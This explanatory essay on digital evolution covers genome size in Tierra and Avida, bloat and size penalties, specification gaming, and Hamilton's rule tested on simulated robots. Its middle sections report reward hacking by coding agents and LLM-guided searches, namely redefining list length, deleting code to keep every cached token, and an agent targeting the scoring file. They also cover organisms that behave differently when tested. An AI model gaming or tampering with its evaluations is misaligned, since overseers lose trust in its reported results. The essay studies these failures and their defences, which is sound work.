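Programs in Tierra shrank because of how Ray divided up processor time. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives the rule. The number of instructions that a program can run in one turn is proportional to *L*^*p*, where *L* is its length and *p* is a power that the experimenter chooses. If the work of copying is proportional to length, the rate at which a program makes copies is proportional to:

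*L*^*p* / *L* = *L*^(*p* − 1)

When *p* is 0, every program gets an equal turn, so a program of 40 instructions copies itself twice as often as one of 80. When *p* is 1, both copy themselves equally often. When *p* is 2, the longer program copies itself twice as often as the shorter one.

When the rule favoured small programs and the mutation rate was about as high as the populations could survive, the programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions. The shortest needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, against 839 for the ancestor's first copy, which made it 5.75 times as efficient. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and using fewer steps per instruction accounts for the rest. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, so selection did not reliably find the shortest program known to be possible.

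When the rule was neutral, most programs had between 80 and 90 instructions for a long time, in one run for more than a billion processor steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over, and Ray never saw such a population return to small sizes. When the rule favoured large programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, write that Tierra selected only for rapid replication, which led to shorter and shorter genomes. Their description fits only the runs that favoured small programs.

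Memory was scarce too, but the system didn't directly penalize large programs, because it chose what to delete by age and errors, not by size. When a large program helped to fill the memory, the program deleted was whichever was next in line. Selection does little to reduce the use of a resource when most of the harm from using it falls on others.

Even in runs that favoured small programs, length mattered mainly because of its effect on copying time. Ray made a program of 79 instructions compete against longer ones. It had no advantage over programs of 80 or 81 instructions. It eliminated a 93-instruction program in about six million steps, but an 89-instruction program in less than one million, because the 89-instruction program needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself.

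Saving time can also require more elaborate code. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, jumped back and copied the next. At the end of one very long run, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that copied three before each check and jump, a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop. This helped to cut the number of steps per copied instruction from 10 to 6. The number would have been 5 without a further adaptation, which used the extra steps to support a way of doubling the program's share of processor time. Since that time came from a common pool, the program left less for its neighbours as well as copying itself more efficiently than its ancestor did, but different features of its code produced these two effects.

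Parasites can weaken the pressure to be small. When Ray started a population with 20 sizes of host, only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million steps. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

### Programs that earn their length

In Avida, programs can get extra processor time by doing calculations. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* (Gupta, LaBar and colleagues, 2016) used nine such calculations, all logic operations. Each one multiplied a program's "merit", which sets its share of processor time, by between 2 for the simplest and 32 for the hardest. A program's fitness was its merit divided by the time it took to copy itself, so a program that gained even the simplest calculation could take twice as long to copy itself without losing fitness.

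The study started with a program of 20 instructions and let populations of 3,600 evolve for 200,000 generations. It used six error rates, from 0.25% to 10% per instruction copied, with 100 populations at each. The programs grew longest where errors were rarest, and the long ones did more calculations and had more essential instructions. Average fitness rose as they grew. Insertions and deletions were equally common, so mutation alone did not tend to lengthen the programs. The long programs used more memory and more copying steps than their ancestor, but they were not wasteful, because they also did much more.

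Gupta and colleagues propose that programs first grew when an insertion duplicated a stretch of code, and that later mutations turned the spare copy into something new. In the lines that led to the fittest programs, 87% of new calculations followed an insertion within the previous 20 ancestors, but 60% followed a deletion in the same span. Both kinds of change were common, so the 87% gives only limited support for the proposal. The direct effects on fitness are better evidence, because insertions usually raised it and deletions usually lowered it.

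At high error rates, the risk of damage kept programs short. At an error rate of 10%, a program of 20 instructions has about a 12% chance of being copied without any error, and a program of 100 has almost no chance. At 0.25%, the chances are about 95% and 78%. Halfway through some runs, Gupta and colleagues swapped the highest and lowest rates. Long programs then shrank as errors became common, and short ones grew as errors became rare. But in the compact programs, more of the instructions served several calculations at once, so a harmful mutation did more damage.

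Ray reports that two Tierra populations without such a check died out after their dominant programs had grown from 400-odd instructions to between 700 and 1,400 while the mutation rate stayed the same. His usual copying error rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 2,500 instructions. At the higher rate, if errors are independent, a program of 80 instructions has a 92% chance of being copied without error, and one of 1,400 has only a 25% chance. Ray suspects that the long programs could rarely copy themselves accurately, in which case selection had not kept them short enough for the population to survive.

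Programs can also keep code after it stops being useful. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, studied Avida populations whose environment changed back and forth. Where the changes were harsh, programs accumulated once-functional code that later mutations had disabled. These populations also switched behaviour more readily than those in milder conditions. The leftover code looks like waste in any single environment, but it may have helped them switch. However, populations from mildly changing environments adapted better to entirely new ones.

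### Bloat, and what a size penalty does

In *genetic programming*, an evolutionary algorithm searches for programs that perform a task, often by swapping pieces of code between two parents. Populations tend to *bloat*, meaning that their programs keep growing although their scores hardly improve. For example, a program that should compute *x* + 1 may compute *x* + 1 + 0 × (…), with hundreds of operations inside the brackets that never affect the answer. If the score depends only on the answer, the extra code does not lower it, even though running that code takes more computing time.

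Extra code doesn't necessarily accumulate just because it doesn't lower a program's score, so bloat also needs a cause. One explanation is that inert code protects working code. Suppose that a program has 10 working instructions, that every child has one altered instruction, and that altering a working one ruins the child. Without inert code, every child is ruined. If the program also has 90 inert instructions, nine out of ten changes fall on those, and the children with these changes keep the parent's score. This protection depends on a fixed number of changes per child. In Avida, every copied instruction has its own risk of error, so adding inert code increases the total number of errors without making the working code safer.

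Another explanation for bloat is that harmless insertions can be larger than harmless removals. A removed piece must lie wholly inside the program's inert part, which limits its size, but an inserted piece can be any size if it lands there. Children that keep their parent's score therefore tend to be longer than the parent. Bloat may also occur because far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that selects only on behaviour is more likely to find a long one. All of these explanations could hold at once.

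The standard remedy is to charge for size:

adjusted score = score − *c* × length

The penalty per instruction, *c*, is hard to choose. Programs keep growing if it is too low, and if it is too high, the search fills up with tiny programs that do nothing useful. The token charge had a similar effect when it filled a market with silent calculators that got the sums wrong.

The Price equation gives one way to choose. When two parents swap pieces and both children enter the population, the swap itself leaves average length unchanged, so any change in average length must come from selection. If programs are copied in proportion to their scores, average length changes by the covariance of length and score, divided by the average score. The penalty subtracts *c* times the variance of length from that covariance. Average length therefore stays constant, on expectation, when:

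*c* = Cov(length, score) / Var(length)

Four programs are enough to show the effect.

| Program | Length | Score | Adjusted score when *c* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 2.2 |
| C | 30 | 7 | 2.8 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Average | 25 | 6 | 2.5 |

The covariance is 17.5 and the variance is 125, so *c* is 0.14. The penalty keeps average length at 25 instead of letting it rise to about 27.9 in one generation. The most successful program is now C, whose score is unusually good for its length, instead of D, which has the best score. An experimenter would have to recalculate *c* in every generation, because the covariance changes as the population does.

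A size penalty therefore makes leanness one of the aims of the search, and the designer sets how much it counts. But if spare copies of code are the raw material for new abilities, as Gupta and colleagues propose, a penalty that removes every idle instruction may produce compact programs that stop improving.

### When the fastest copier loses

Even when programs compete only to leave the most offspring, the fastest copier does not always win. Suppose a fast program makes 10 offspring per generation, but only 30% are intact, while a slow one makes 5, and 80% are intact. If damaged offspring leave no descendants, the fast program has 10 × 0.3 = 3 successful offspring and the slow one has 5 × 0.8 = 4. Starting from equal numbers, slow programs outnumber fast ones by about 18 to 1 after ten generations.

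Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing fitness as a landscape, where nearby points are similar genomes and height is reproductive rate. A fast program whose mutants mostly fail sits on a narrow peak, and a slower one whose mutants mostly still work sits on a broad, flat hill. Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Avida in 2001. According to a summary by Canino-Koning and colleagues, programs that copied themselves more slowly but withstood mutations better tended to outcompete faster, more fragile ones at high mutation rates. Other researchers followed this up in the laboratory with viruses that infect bacteria.

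Canino-Koning and colleagues also give a formula that shows where shares like 30% and 80% could come from. If *μ* is the chance of an error per instruction, *l* is the length of the program and *p* is the fraction of mutations that do harm, the chance that an offspring has no harmful mutation is:

(1 − *μp*)^*l*

Two programs could have the same length and differ only in how well they tolerate errors. If each has 20 instructions and an error rate of 10% per instruction, about 30% of offspring escape harm when 58% of mutations are harmful, and about 80% escape when only 11% are.

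The winner depends on the mutation rate. If fewer errors occurred and the intact shares rose to 60% and 90%, the fast program would have 6 successful offspring and the slow one 4.5, and speed would win again. Harris gives a general version for a smooth peak and small random mutations. The long-run growth rate of a population living on the peak is:

λ = *f* × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2)

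Here *f* is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of traits that can vary, and *ν* is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. Suppose two traits can vary. A peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation has a *ν* of 1 and a growth rate of about 3.8. A peak of height 5 that is five times as wide has a *ν* of 0.04 and a growth rate of about 4.1, so the lower peak wins. If mutations are half as large, the rates become 6.1 and 4.5, and the higher peak wins.

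The claim that selection maximises speed is therefore true only when errors are rare or damage fast and slow variants equally. Otherwise, selection can favour slower variants that produce more working offspring. The winner in the first example copies itself half as fast as the loser. This does not make competition less severe, since a slow, error-tolerant program can displace its rivals as completely as a fast one. Harris notes that the formula assumes mutations are equally likely in both directions, so it does not apply to AI systems that design themselves.

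## How evolved solutions exploit the scoring rule

A penalty on length can fail because the score, like that of every scoring rule, is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when a candidate earns a high score without doing the task. Evolutionary search tends to find such candidates, and it copies them as often as candidates that earn the same score by doing the task.

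### Why search finds the gaps

In practice, the designer of the cleaning robot would need a way to measure cleaning, such as a camera that detects dirt on the floor. A plan that pushed the dirt under the rug would then score as well as one that removed it, and better if it used less battery. The algorithm receives only the measures of cleaning and battery use, so it can't favor the plan that removes the dirt.

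A larger search is also more likely to find an exploit, which is a candidate that gets a false high score. Suppose one new candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. An engineer who writes 20 candidates by hand has a 0.2% chance of producing one by accident. A search that generates 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance, and one that generates 50,000 has a chance of more than 99%. One exploit is enough, because the search then makes copies of it.

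An exploit may also be easier to reach than a real solution. Lehman and colleagues think this is often true. They also think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They chose their 32 stories from more than 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

In his 1994 work, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them fast enough to score well. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

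GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scored candidates by the number of tests they passed. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

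### How fast one exploit can spread

*Selection strength* is how much a higher score increases a candidate's chance of being copied. It is easy to adjust in *tournament selection*, where the algorithm draws *k* candidates at random from the population, copies the best one into the next generation, and repeats this until it has made *N* copies, where *N* is the population size. If *k* is 1, the score has no effect, and selection gets stronger as *k* increases.

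Suppose that one member has an exploit with the highest score of all, and that copying is exact. If a share *q* of the population lacks the exploit, a tournament passes on a program without it only when all *k* members lack it, which has a chance of *q*^*k*. The share therefore changes from *q* to *q*^*k* in one generation. It starts at 1 − 1/*N*, and for a large population it is about e^(−*k*^*t*/*N*) after *t* generations. The takeover is more or less complete when this falls to 1/*N*, or one member. Solving for *t* gives the takeover time:

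*t* ≈ (ln *N* + ln ln *N*) / ln *k*

In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of two, an exploit takes over in (ln 1,000 + ln(ln 1,000)) / ln 2, or about 13, generations. It makes up 3% of the population after 5 generations, 64% after 10 and 98% after 12. Tournaments of five shorten the takeover to between 5 and 6 generations. A larger population gives little protection, since with tournaments of two the exploit would take over even a million members in about 24 generations.

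Chance can change this, because when *k* is 2, a single exploit has about a 14% chance of missing every tournament in its first generation, and it is then lost unless the algorithm always keeps its best member. Mutations may also break some of the copies. The size of an exploit's lead doesn't affect its chance of winning a tournament, but it matters in the milder method described earlier, which chooses parents in proportion to their scores. If 999 programs score 3 and one exploit falsely scores ten billion, that method will choose the exploit as a parent almost every time.

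The *island model* slows a takeover by dividing the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. Suppose the 1,000 members live on ten islands of 100, arranged in a ring, and each island sends its best members to both neighbours every 20 generations. An exploit fills its own island in about 9 generations but takes five exchanges to reach the far side of the ring, so the takeover lasts roughly 90 to 110 generations instead of 13. This gives people more time to notice the exploit, but the exchanges still pass on whatever scores highest.

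A population can also keep candidates that are good at different things. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves *harnesses*, which are the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Each place in the population goes to the best harness for a particular balance between working code and secure code, and a new harness can take at most two places. This should limit the spread of an exploit that helps with only one aim. But a harness with false perfect scores on both would be best at every balance, so its descendants could still fill the population.

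Programs with different code can still behave alike. Among 31 scored harnesses, Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between how much two harnesses differed in code and how much they differed in score. A population of varied-looking programs could therefore contain many versions of one exploit.

### Exploits in programs written by language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a prominent example of a search in which a language model writes the changes. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs.

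In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026), 11 mathematicians had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems. They often had to deal with programs that exploited the scoring function. One mathematician described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A scoring function that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program supplies. Protecting the scoring function's code doesn't prevent this kind of exploit, because the program controls a value that the function relies on.

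Another participant said that experiments that seemed to be going well were often cheating. The study relies on interviews, messages and logs and doesn't count the exploits, so it doesn't show what share of experiments they affected. Employees of the company that built AlphaEvolve wrote the study, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Designers sometimes have to use a score that doesn't exactly match their goal. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces, in any number of dimensions) as possible. Counting the hyperplanes gave the search too little guidance, because most changes didn't change the count. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The team suggested a high penalty for missed edges. Increasing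 the reward for partial progress may make it easier for incomplete solutions to score well.

A search for ways to save memory went wrong because of a simpler oversight. When a language model reads a long prompt, it caches intermediate results for every token, and this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved policies for choosing which tokens to keep. They scored each policy by how well the language model performed on a set of long-prompt tasks after the policy had discarded most of the cache.

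The researchers started four runs of 500 rounds each from a policy quite unlike the one they eventually recommend. Two runs reported a score of 95.6 for policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens, close to the 95.7 the model scored with nothing discarded. Both policies had kept every token, because the model that rewrote them had deleted a few characters of code that shortened the token list, and the scoring program never checked how many tokens the policies returned. When the researchers restored the missing characters, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the recommended policy.

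The two runs divided their populations into nine and twelve islands, but the exploit still won in both. The exploit was also much closer to the starting point than a good solution. It needed one small deletion, while none of the four runs found the kind of policy that scored 84.6 without exploiting the scoring rule.

A later run of 1,500 rounds did find a policy that didn't exploit the scoring rule. In round 1,073, its best policy scored 90.7 in a slightly easier setting, where the recommended policy scored 91.2. By round 1,264, a policy that kept everything had replaced it with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the earlier policy. The harmful edit was in a part of the program that a comment marked as off limits, but the software didn't enforce this restriction or mention it in its instructions to the language model.

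Yu and colleagues describe a search that produced a false security score. The search evolved harnesses that helped a language model complete code in real software projects. Each task came with tests of whether the code worked and an attack the code had to withstand. The original harness met both requirements in 46.7% of 30 tasks. In one version of the search, the model rewriting the harness could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that passed at least as many of the functional tests as before. The winning harness from this version scored 100% on both requirements, but when the researchers read the code written with it, they found that the code was not secure.

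The perfect score in that search did not come from tampering with the grader, because the candidates ran in a sealed environment and the system restored the scoring files before each evaluation. In a separate trial without these protections, the agent immediately targeted the scoring file, and the reported scores were all 100%.

### Conditions that every valid answer meets

The most direct fix is an *invariant*, a condition that every valid answer must meet. Poudel and colleagues now require any policy that picks individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates. They treat any output that violates this condition as invalid, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for it.

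Mathematics sometimes gives an upper limit on valid scores, so any score above it must be false. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs that place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square. The score is the sum of the circles' radii. Some programs scored above ten billion. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π, and the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers discarded scores above 3, which can't have removed any valid answer. But this cutoff would let through a false score of 2.7, even though the best valid packings score about 2.636.

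Closing one loophole in a scoring rule may expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started lowest. This produced top-heavy creatures on long poles, which kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they fell.

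AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI critic that checks an experiment for known kinds of exploit before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search. Participants often ran a short trial, looked at the results and corrected the scoring rule before starting a run of several days.

### Tests that play no part in selection

A *held-out test* uses tasks that the search never used for selection, so it can reveal a false score without anyone having to guess how the exploit works. Yu and colleagues compared harnesses on 30 tasks used in the search and 30 held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of software crash. The table shows how much each method raised the percentage of tasks in which the code withstood the attack, compared with the original harness.

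| Search method | Gain on search tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-harness, selecting for working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-harness, selecting for security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 |

Meta-harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine are earlier systems that evolve the code around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine lost its whole gain on the unfamiliar tasks. Several of its harnesses had assumptions about the bugs in the search tasks built into them, such as that every problem was the same type of memory error. One task is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

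Scores can fall on new tasks even without an exploit. If 20 harnesses each have a 50% chance of success on every task, the best of them will score about 67% on a set of 30 by luck alone, then about 50% on the next set. The unfamiliar tasks may also have been harder to improve on. Luck can also inflate scores on held-out tasks if a designer keeps using them to choose between candidates, because they then become part of the selection. Yu and colleagues used their held-out tasks only for evaluation.

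Candidates may also behave differently when they are being tested. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if the mutation made it replicate faster. Replication rates levelled off but later began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

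Ofria then gave the test environment the same variety of inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Requiring five passes in a row would have cut this to 3%, but an organism that performed them only a tenth of the time would still have had a 59% chance of passing all five. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along whole family lines.

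### A second check before copying

An evolutionary algorithm can stop an exploit from having descendants by removing it before choosing parents. Ishibashi and colleagues built this into Vesper, a system in which coding agents rewrite programs. After a program is scored, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs judged to be exploits can't become parents. This could matter a great deal in Vesper because it drew 70% of its parents from the top fifth by score, and its five islands held at most five programs each. The top fifth of a full island is one program, so a single high-scoring exploit could otherwise supply most of that island's parents.

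They tested the check on the circle problem with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. They also varied whether the agents could look up past attempts. Each condition had two runs and the same token budget.

| Model | Past attempts available | Best valid score with check | Best valid score without check | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
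| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved results for the stronger model, but their figures show a tie and a loss. The check used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs, which is one likely reason it did no better.

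The success of the runs without the check is more surprising, since programs with scores in the billions could become parents. These runs may have found good packings before the exploits could prevent it, because the stronger model matched AlphaEvolve's result within about a tenth of the budget. A coding agent can also rewrite an exploit into a valid program, which the takeover formula leaves out. But the researchers could pick out the valid results afterwards only because they knew no real packing scores above 3. In a problem with no such limit, the main benefit of a second check may be to show which results to trust.

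The paper also concludes that more capable models produce more exploits. The unchecked runs support this, because absurd scores appeared only with the stronger model. The agents could read the scoring code, and a stronger model may be better at spotting its weaknesses. But the evidence covers only one problem and two models, and GPT-5.1-Codex-mini made all the judgements behind the flagged percentages.

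A checker is also part of the selection process, so even if it catches 19 exploits out of 20, the one it misses can still spread. Human reviewers may miss exploits in much the same way. Yu and colleagues use a language model to reject changes that seem to fit only the search tasks. They don't show it the failures that led to a change, because it would then accept almost any change. They also designed a trial that tests the model on known faults they plant, but they report no detection rates and note that the trial covers only faults people thought of.

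### Tests that evolve

If fixed tests have gaps, a designer could evolve the tests alongside the programs, so that new tests appear as programs start passing the old ones. The tests then need their own scoring rule. For example, three programs might be meant to sort a list. One sorts it correctly, one returns an empty list, and one returns the list unchanged.

| Test | Correct program | Empty list | Unchanged list | Programs failed | Pairs of programs separated |
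|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1 | 2 |
| Output has every item of the input | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 | 2 |
| Output has more items than the input | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3 | 0 |
| Output is empty | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 | 2 |

If a test scores a point for every program that fails it, a test that no correct program could pass can win. Scoring tests by how many pairs of programs they separate can eliminate that test, but one that rewards the wrong program can still score as well as a sensible one. The designer still has to supply some fixed knowledge of correct answers, such as a few cases that people have checked.

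Evolving tests may also lose the ability to catch an old exploit, just as the predator robots lost the ability to avoid walls. After the exploit disappears, the tests for it could die out, and the exploit could then return. Keeping an archive of old tests should prevent this, but it means running more tests on every program.

Yu and colleagues' harnesses contain tests of their own code, and the search can rewrite these tests along with the rest of the harness. The easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it, so a fixed check outside the harness rejects any new version that lacks one of its parent's tests.

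### Ruthless or indifferent?

Like the silent calculators, the insecure harness was ruthless in the broad sense, because it gained its place by undermining an aim that the score did not measure. But most of these cases show no tendency to harm rivals. The cache policies that kept everything affected other policies only by outscoring them, as a genuine improvement would have. The program that deleted the target files even raised its competitors' scores.

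Selection didn't favour exploits for their own sake either. After researchers closed the loopholes, Sims's creatures evolved other ways of moving and GenProg produced working repairs. An exploit may start as a mistake, as the missing characters in the cache policies probably did, or a coding agent may write one after studying the scoring code. Selection acts on the score in both cases, so "indifferent" describes it better than "ruthless".

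The exploits weren't reliably efficient. The cache policies used about eight times the memory they were allowed. Some GenProg programs slept forever, because the limit on computing covered only processor time. They used almost no processor time, but they never finished the job.

An evolved solution can do damage even when its score doesn't reward harm. Anyone who trusted the harness's perfect score might have released insecure software. If harming a rival does raise a candidate's score, selection will favour it as readily as any other behaviour that raises the score, as it did with the five-in-a-row player. The cache policies could not gain by harming each other, since no policy's score depended on how another performed.

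## Relatedness and team selection

When members of a population affect each other's success, selection can also act on how they treat each other. Helpers dwindled in the earlier example because their help reached everybody equally and each member left copies according to its own success. A breeder can change the first condition by grouping similar members, so that help mostly reaches other helpers, or the second by scoring and copying whole groups.

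### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 Bill Hamilton, the biologist who classified social behaviour by its effects on reproduction, worked out when altruism can spread. Suppose that an act of help costs the helper *c* copies and gives the recipient *b* extra copies. Altruism then spreads if:

*rb* > *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more likely partners are to share a variant than two random members of the population.

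The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that each member has one partner and that a share *p* of the population are helpers. With probability *r*, the partner has the same variant as the member because of the way pairs form. Otherwise the partner is a random draw, with a chance *p* of being a helper. If a member that neither gives nor receives help leaves *w*₀ copies, the average numbers of copies are:

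helper: *w*₀ − *c* + *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]

non-helper: *w*₀ + *b*(1 − *r*)*p*

The difference is *rb* − *c*, so helpers leave more copies whenever *rb* is greater than *c*. The share of helpers, *p*, cancels out. If a helper gives up one copy and its partner gains four, unrelated helpers leave one copy fewer than non-helpers. At a relatedness of 0.25 both leave the same number, and at 0.5 helpers leave one more. The Price equation gives the same rule for traits that vary by degree, where *r* is the covariance between a member's trait and its partner's, divided by the variance of the trait.

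Relatedness depends on the rest of the population as well as on the two partners. Two robots with identical programs have an *r* of 1 if the other robots have different programs. If every robot has the same program, there is no variation for selection to act on. Relatedness in animals usually comes from family ties, but the rule doesn't require them. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* applies the idea to robots that learn from each other. These robots can give up part of their own chances of survival to help robots they share information with.

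### An experiment with 500 populations

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Each group had eight robots and eight food items in a small arena. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to a white wall. It could keep the reward, worth *c*, or give it away, in which case the other seven robots split a reward worth *b*. Each robot had a small neural network with two outputs that controlled its wheels and a third that determined whether it kept or shared the reward. Its genome was 33 numbers that set the strengths of the network's connections.

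Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Robots became parents in proportion to their own rewards, including what others had shared with them, so selection acted on individuals. The experimenters combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

They set relatedness by filling groups with clones. In a group of eight robots with clones in the ratio 6:1:1, each of the six identical robots has five clones among its seven groupmates. The other two robots have none. Average relatedness is therefore (6 × 5/7) / 8, or about 0.54. The same method gives the other values, if we ignore the tiny chance that two robots drawn from the whole population are clones.

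| Clones in a group of eight | Calculation | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight identical | (8 × 7/7) / 8 | 1 |
| 7:1 | (7 × 6/7) / 8 | 0.75 |
| 6:1:1 | (6 × 5/7) / 8 | 0.54 |
| 3:3:2 | (6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7) / 8 | 0.25 |
| Eight robots placed at random | 0 | 0 |

Robots shared about half of their food in the first generation, because their genomes were random. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing increases when *r* is greater than *c*/*b* and decreases when *r* is smaller, which happened at every cost-benefit ratio. When the ratio was 0.01, for example, robots gave up very little by sharing, and related robots shared nearly all their food, but unrelated robots still shared almost none.

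In the four combinations where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, average sharing stayed close to one half, but populations differed widely. After adjustment for the average level of sharing, the variation among them was more than ten times as great as in the other combinations. Keeping and sharing were equally good for a robot's genes, so some populations drifted by chance towards sharing and others away from it.

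Sharing never quite reached 0% or 100%, because mutation kept producing robots that behaved differently. It came closer to these limits when *r* and *c*/*b* were further apart, because selection was then stronger.

The experimenters fixed the costs and benefits and made them add up, so a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. The rule was therefore unlikely to fail in that respect. The experiment was a harder test of the assumptions about genes. Simple derivations of the rule assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. When Waibel and colleagues introduced medium-sized mutations in two of the combinations, more than 40% changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on whether the robot also had another mutation. The rule still predicted the outcome. It might do worse where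 help is worth more if others help too, as it often is in nature.

The robots also got much better at collecting food during the experiment. Whether they gave the reward away depended instead on relatedness and how much they lost by doing so.

The robots did not need rich communication or an ability to recognise relatives in order to cooperate. They all looked alike, started in random positions and could not remember past encounters. Unrelated partners can sometimes sustain cooperation by returning favours, but these robots had no way to do that. Jean-Baptiste André and Stefano Nolfi studied this kind of reciprocity in other evolved robots.

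### Copying whole teams

Relatedness describes who shares a group, while the *level of selection* describes whether the breeder scores and copies individuals or whole groups. A breeder can set the two independently, but they are easy to confuse because both can favour helping.

Suppose that each helper in a team of *n* pays a cost *c* and provides a total benefit *b* to its teammates. If scores determine the number of copies, a helper's average advantage over a non-helper is:

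| Team composition | Copying individuals | Copying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random members | −*c* | (*b* − *c*) / *n* |
| Clones | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

In large populations of random teams, helpers and non-helpers have equally helpful teammates on average. If the breeder copies individuals, helping declines, because helpers bear its cost without receiving more help than non-helpers. In a team of clones, a helper's teammates all help too, so helping spreads if the benefit *b* exceeds the cost *c*. This holds whether the breeder copies the best individuals or the best teams, since every member of a team has the same genome.

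Team selection can favour help among unrelated members, but only weakly. Each helper adds *b* − *c* to its team's total, and the breeder splits the credit equally among all *n* members. With a benefit *b* of 4, a cost *c* of 1 and teams of ten, the advantage of helping is 3 among clones and 0.3 in random teams. The same dilution affects every other useful trait. A robot that is good at finding food gets only a tenth of the credit, and a bad robot on a good team leaves as many copies as its teammates.

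That calculation assumes that the breeder mixes the members again in every generation. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers groups that persist. Members reproduce inside their groups, and groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. When one group splits, another disappears, so the number of groups stays the same. Selection can then favour cooperation if:

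*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Here *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. The condition holds when selection is weak, groups rarely split and nobody moves between them. With 100 groups of ten, the recipient has to gain only 1.1 times what the helper loses. That rises to 11 times with ten groups of 100, because there are fewer groups to select among and free riders have more room to spread inside each one.

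Rearranging the condition gives *b* × *m*/(*m* + *n*) > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *m*/(*m* + *n*) in place of *r*. The resemblance makes sense because the members of a new group all come from one old group and so tend to share variants. Relatedness therefore arises on its own when groups persist and split, although a laboratory can vary it separately from the level of selection.

### Four ways to breed a robot team

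*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) tested all four combinations of team composition and level of selection. Each population had 100 teams of ten simulated robots, which pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot could move a small token alone and earn a point for itself. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned a point for every robot on the team, including those that hadn't helped.

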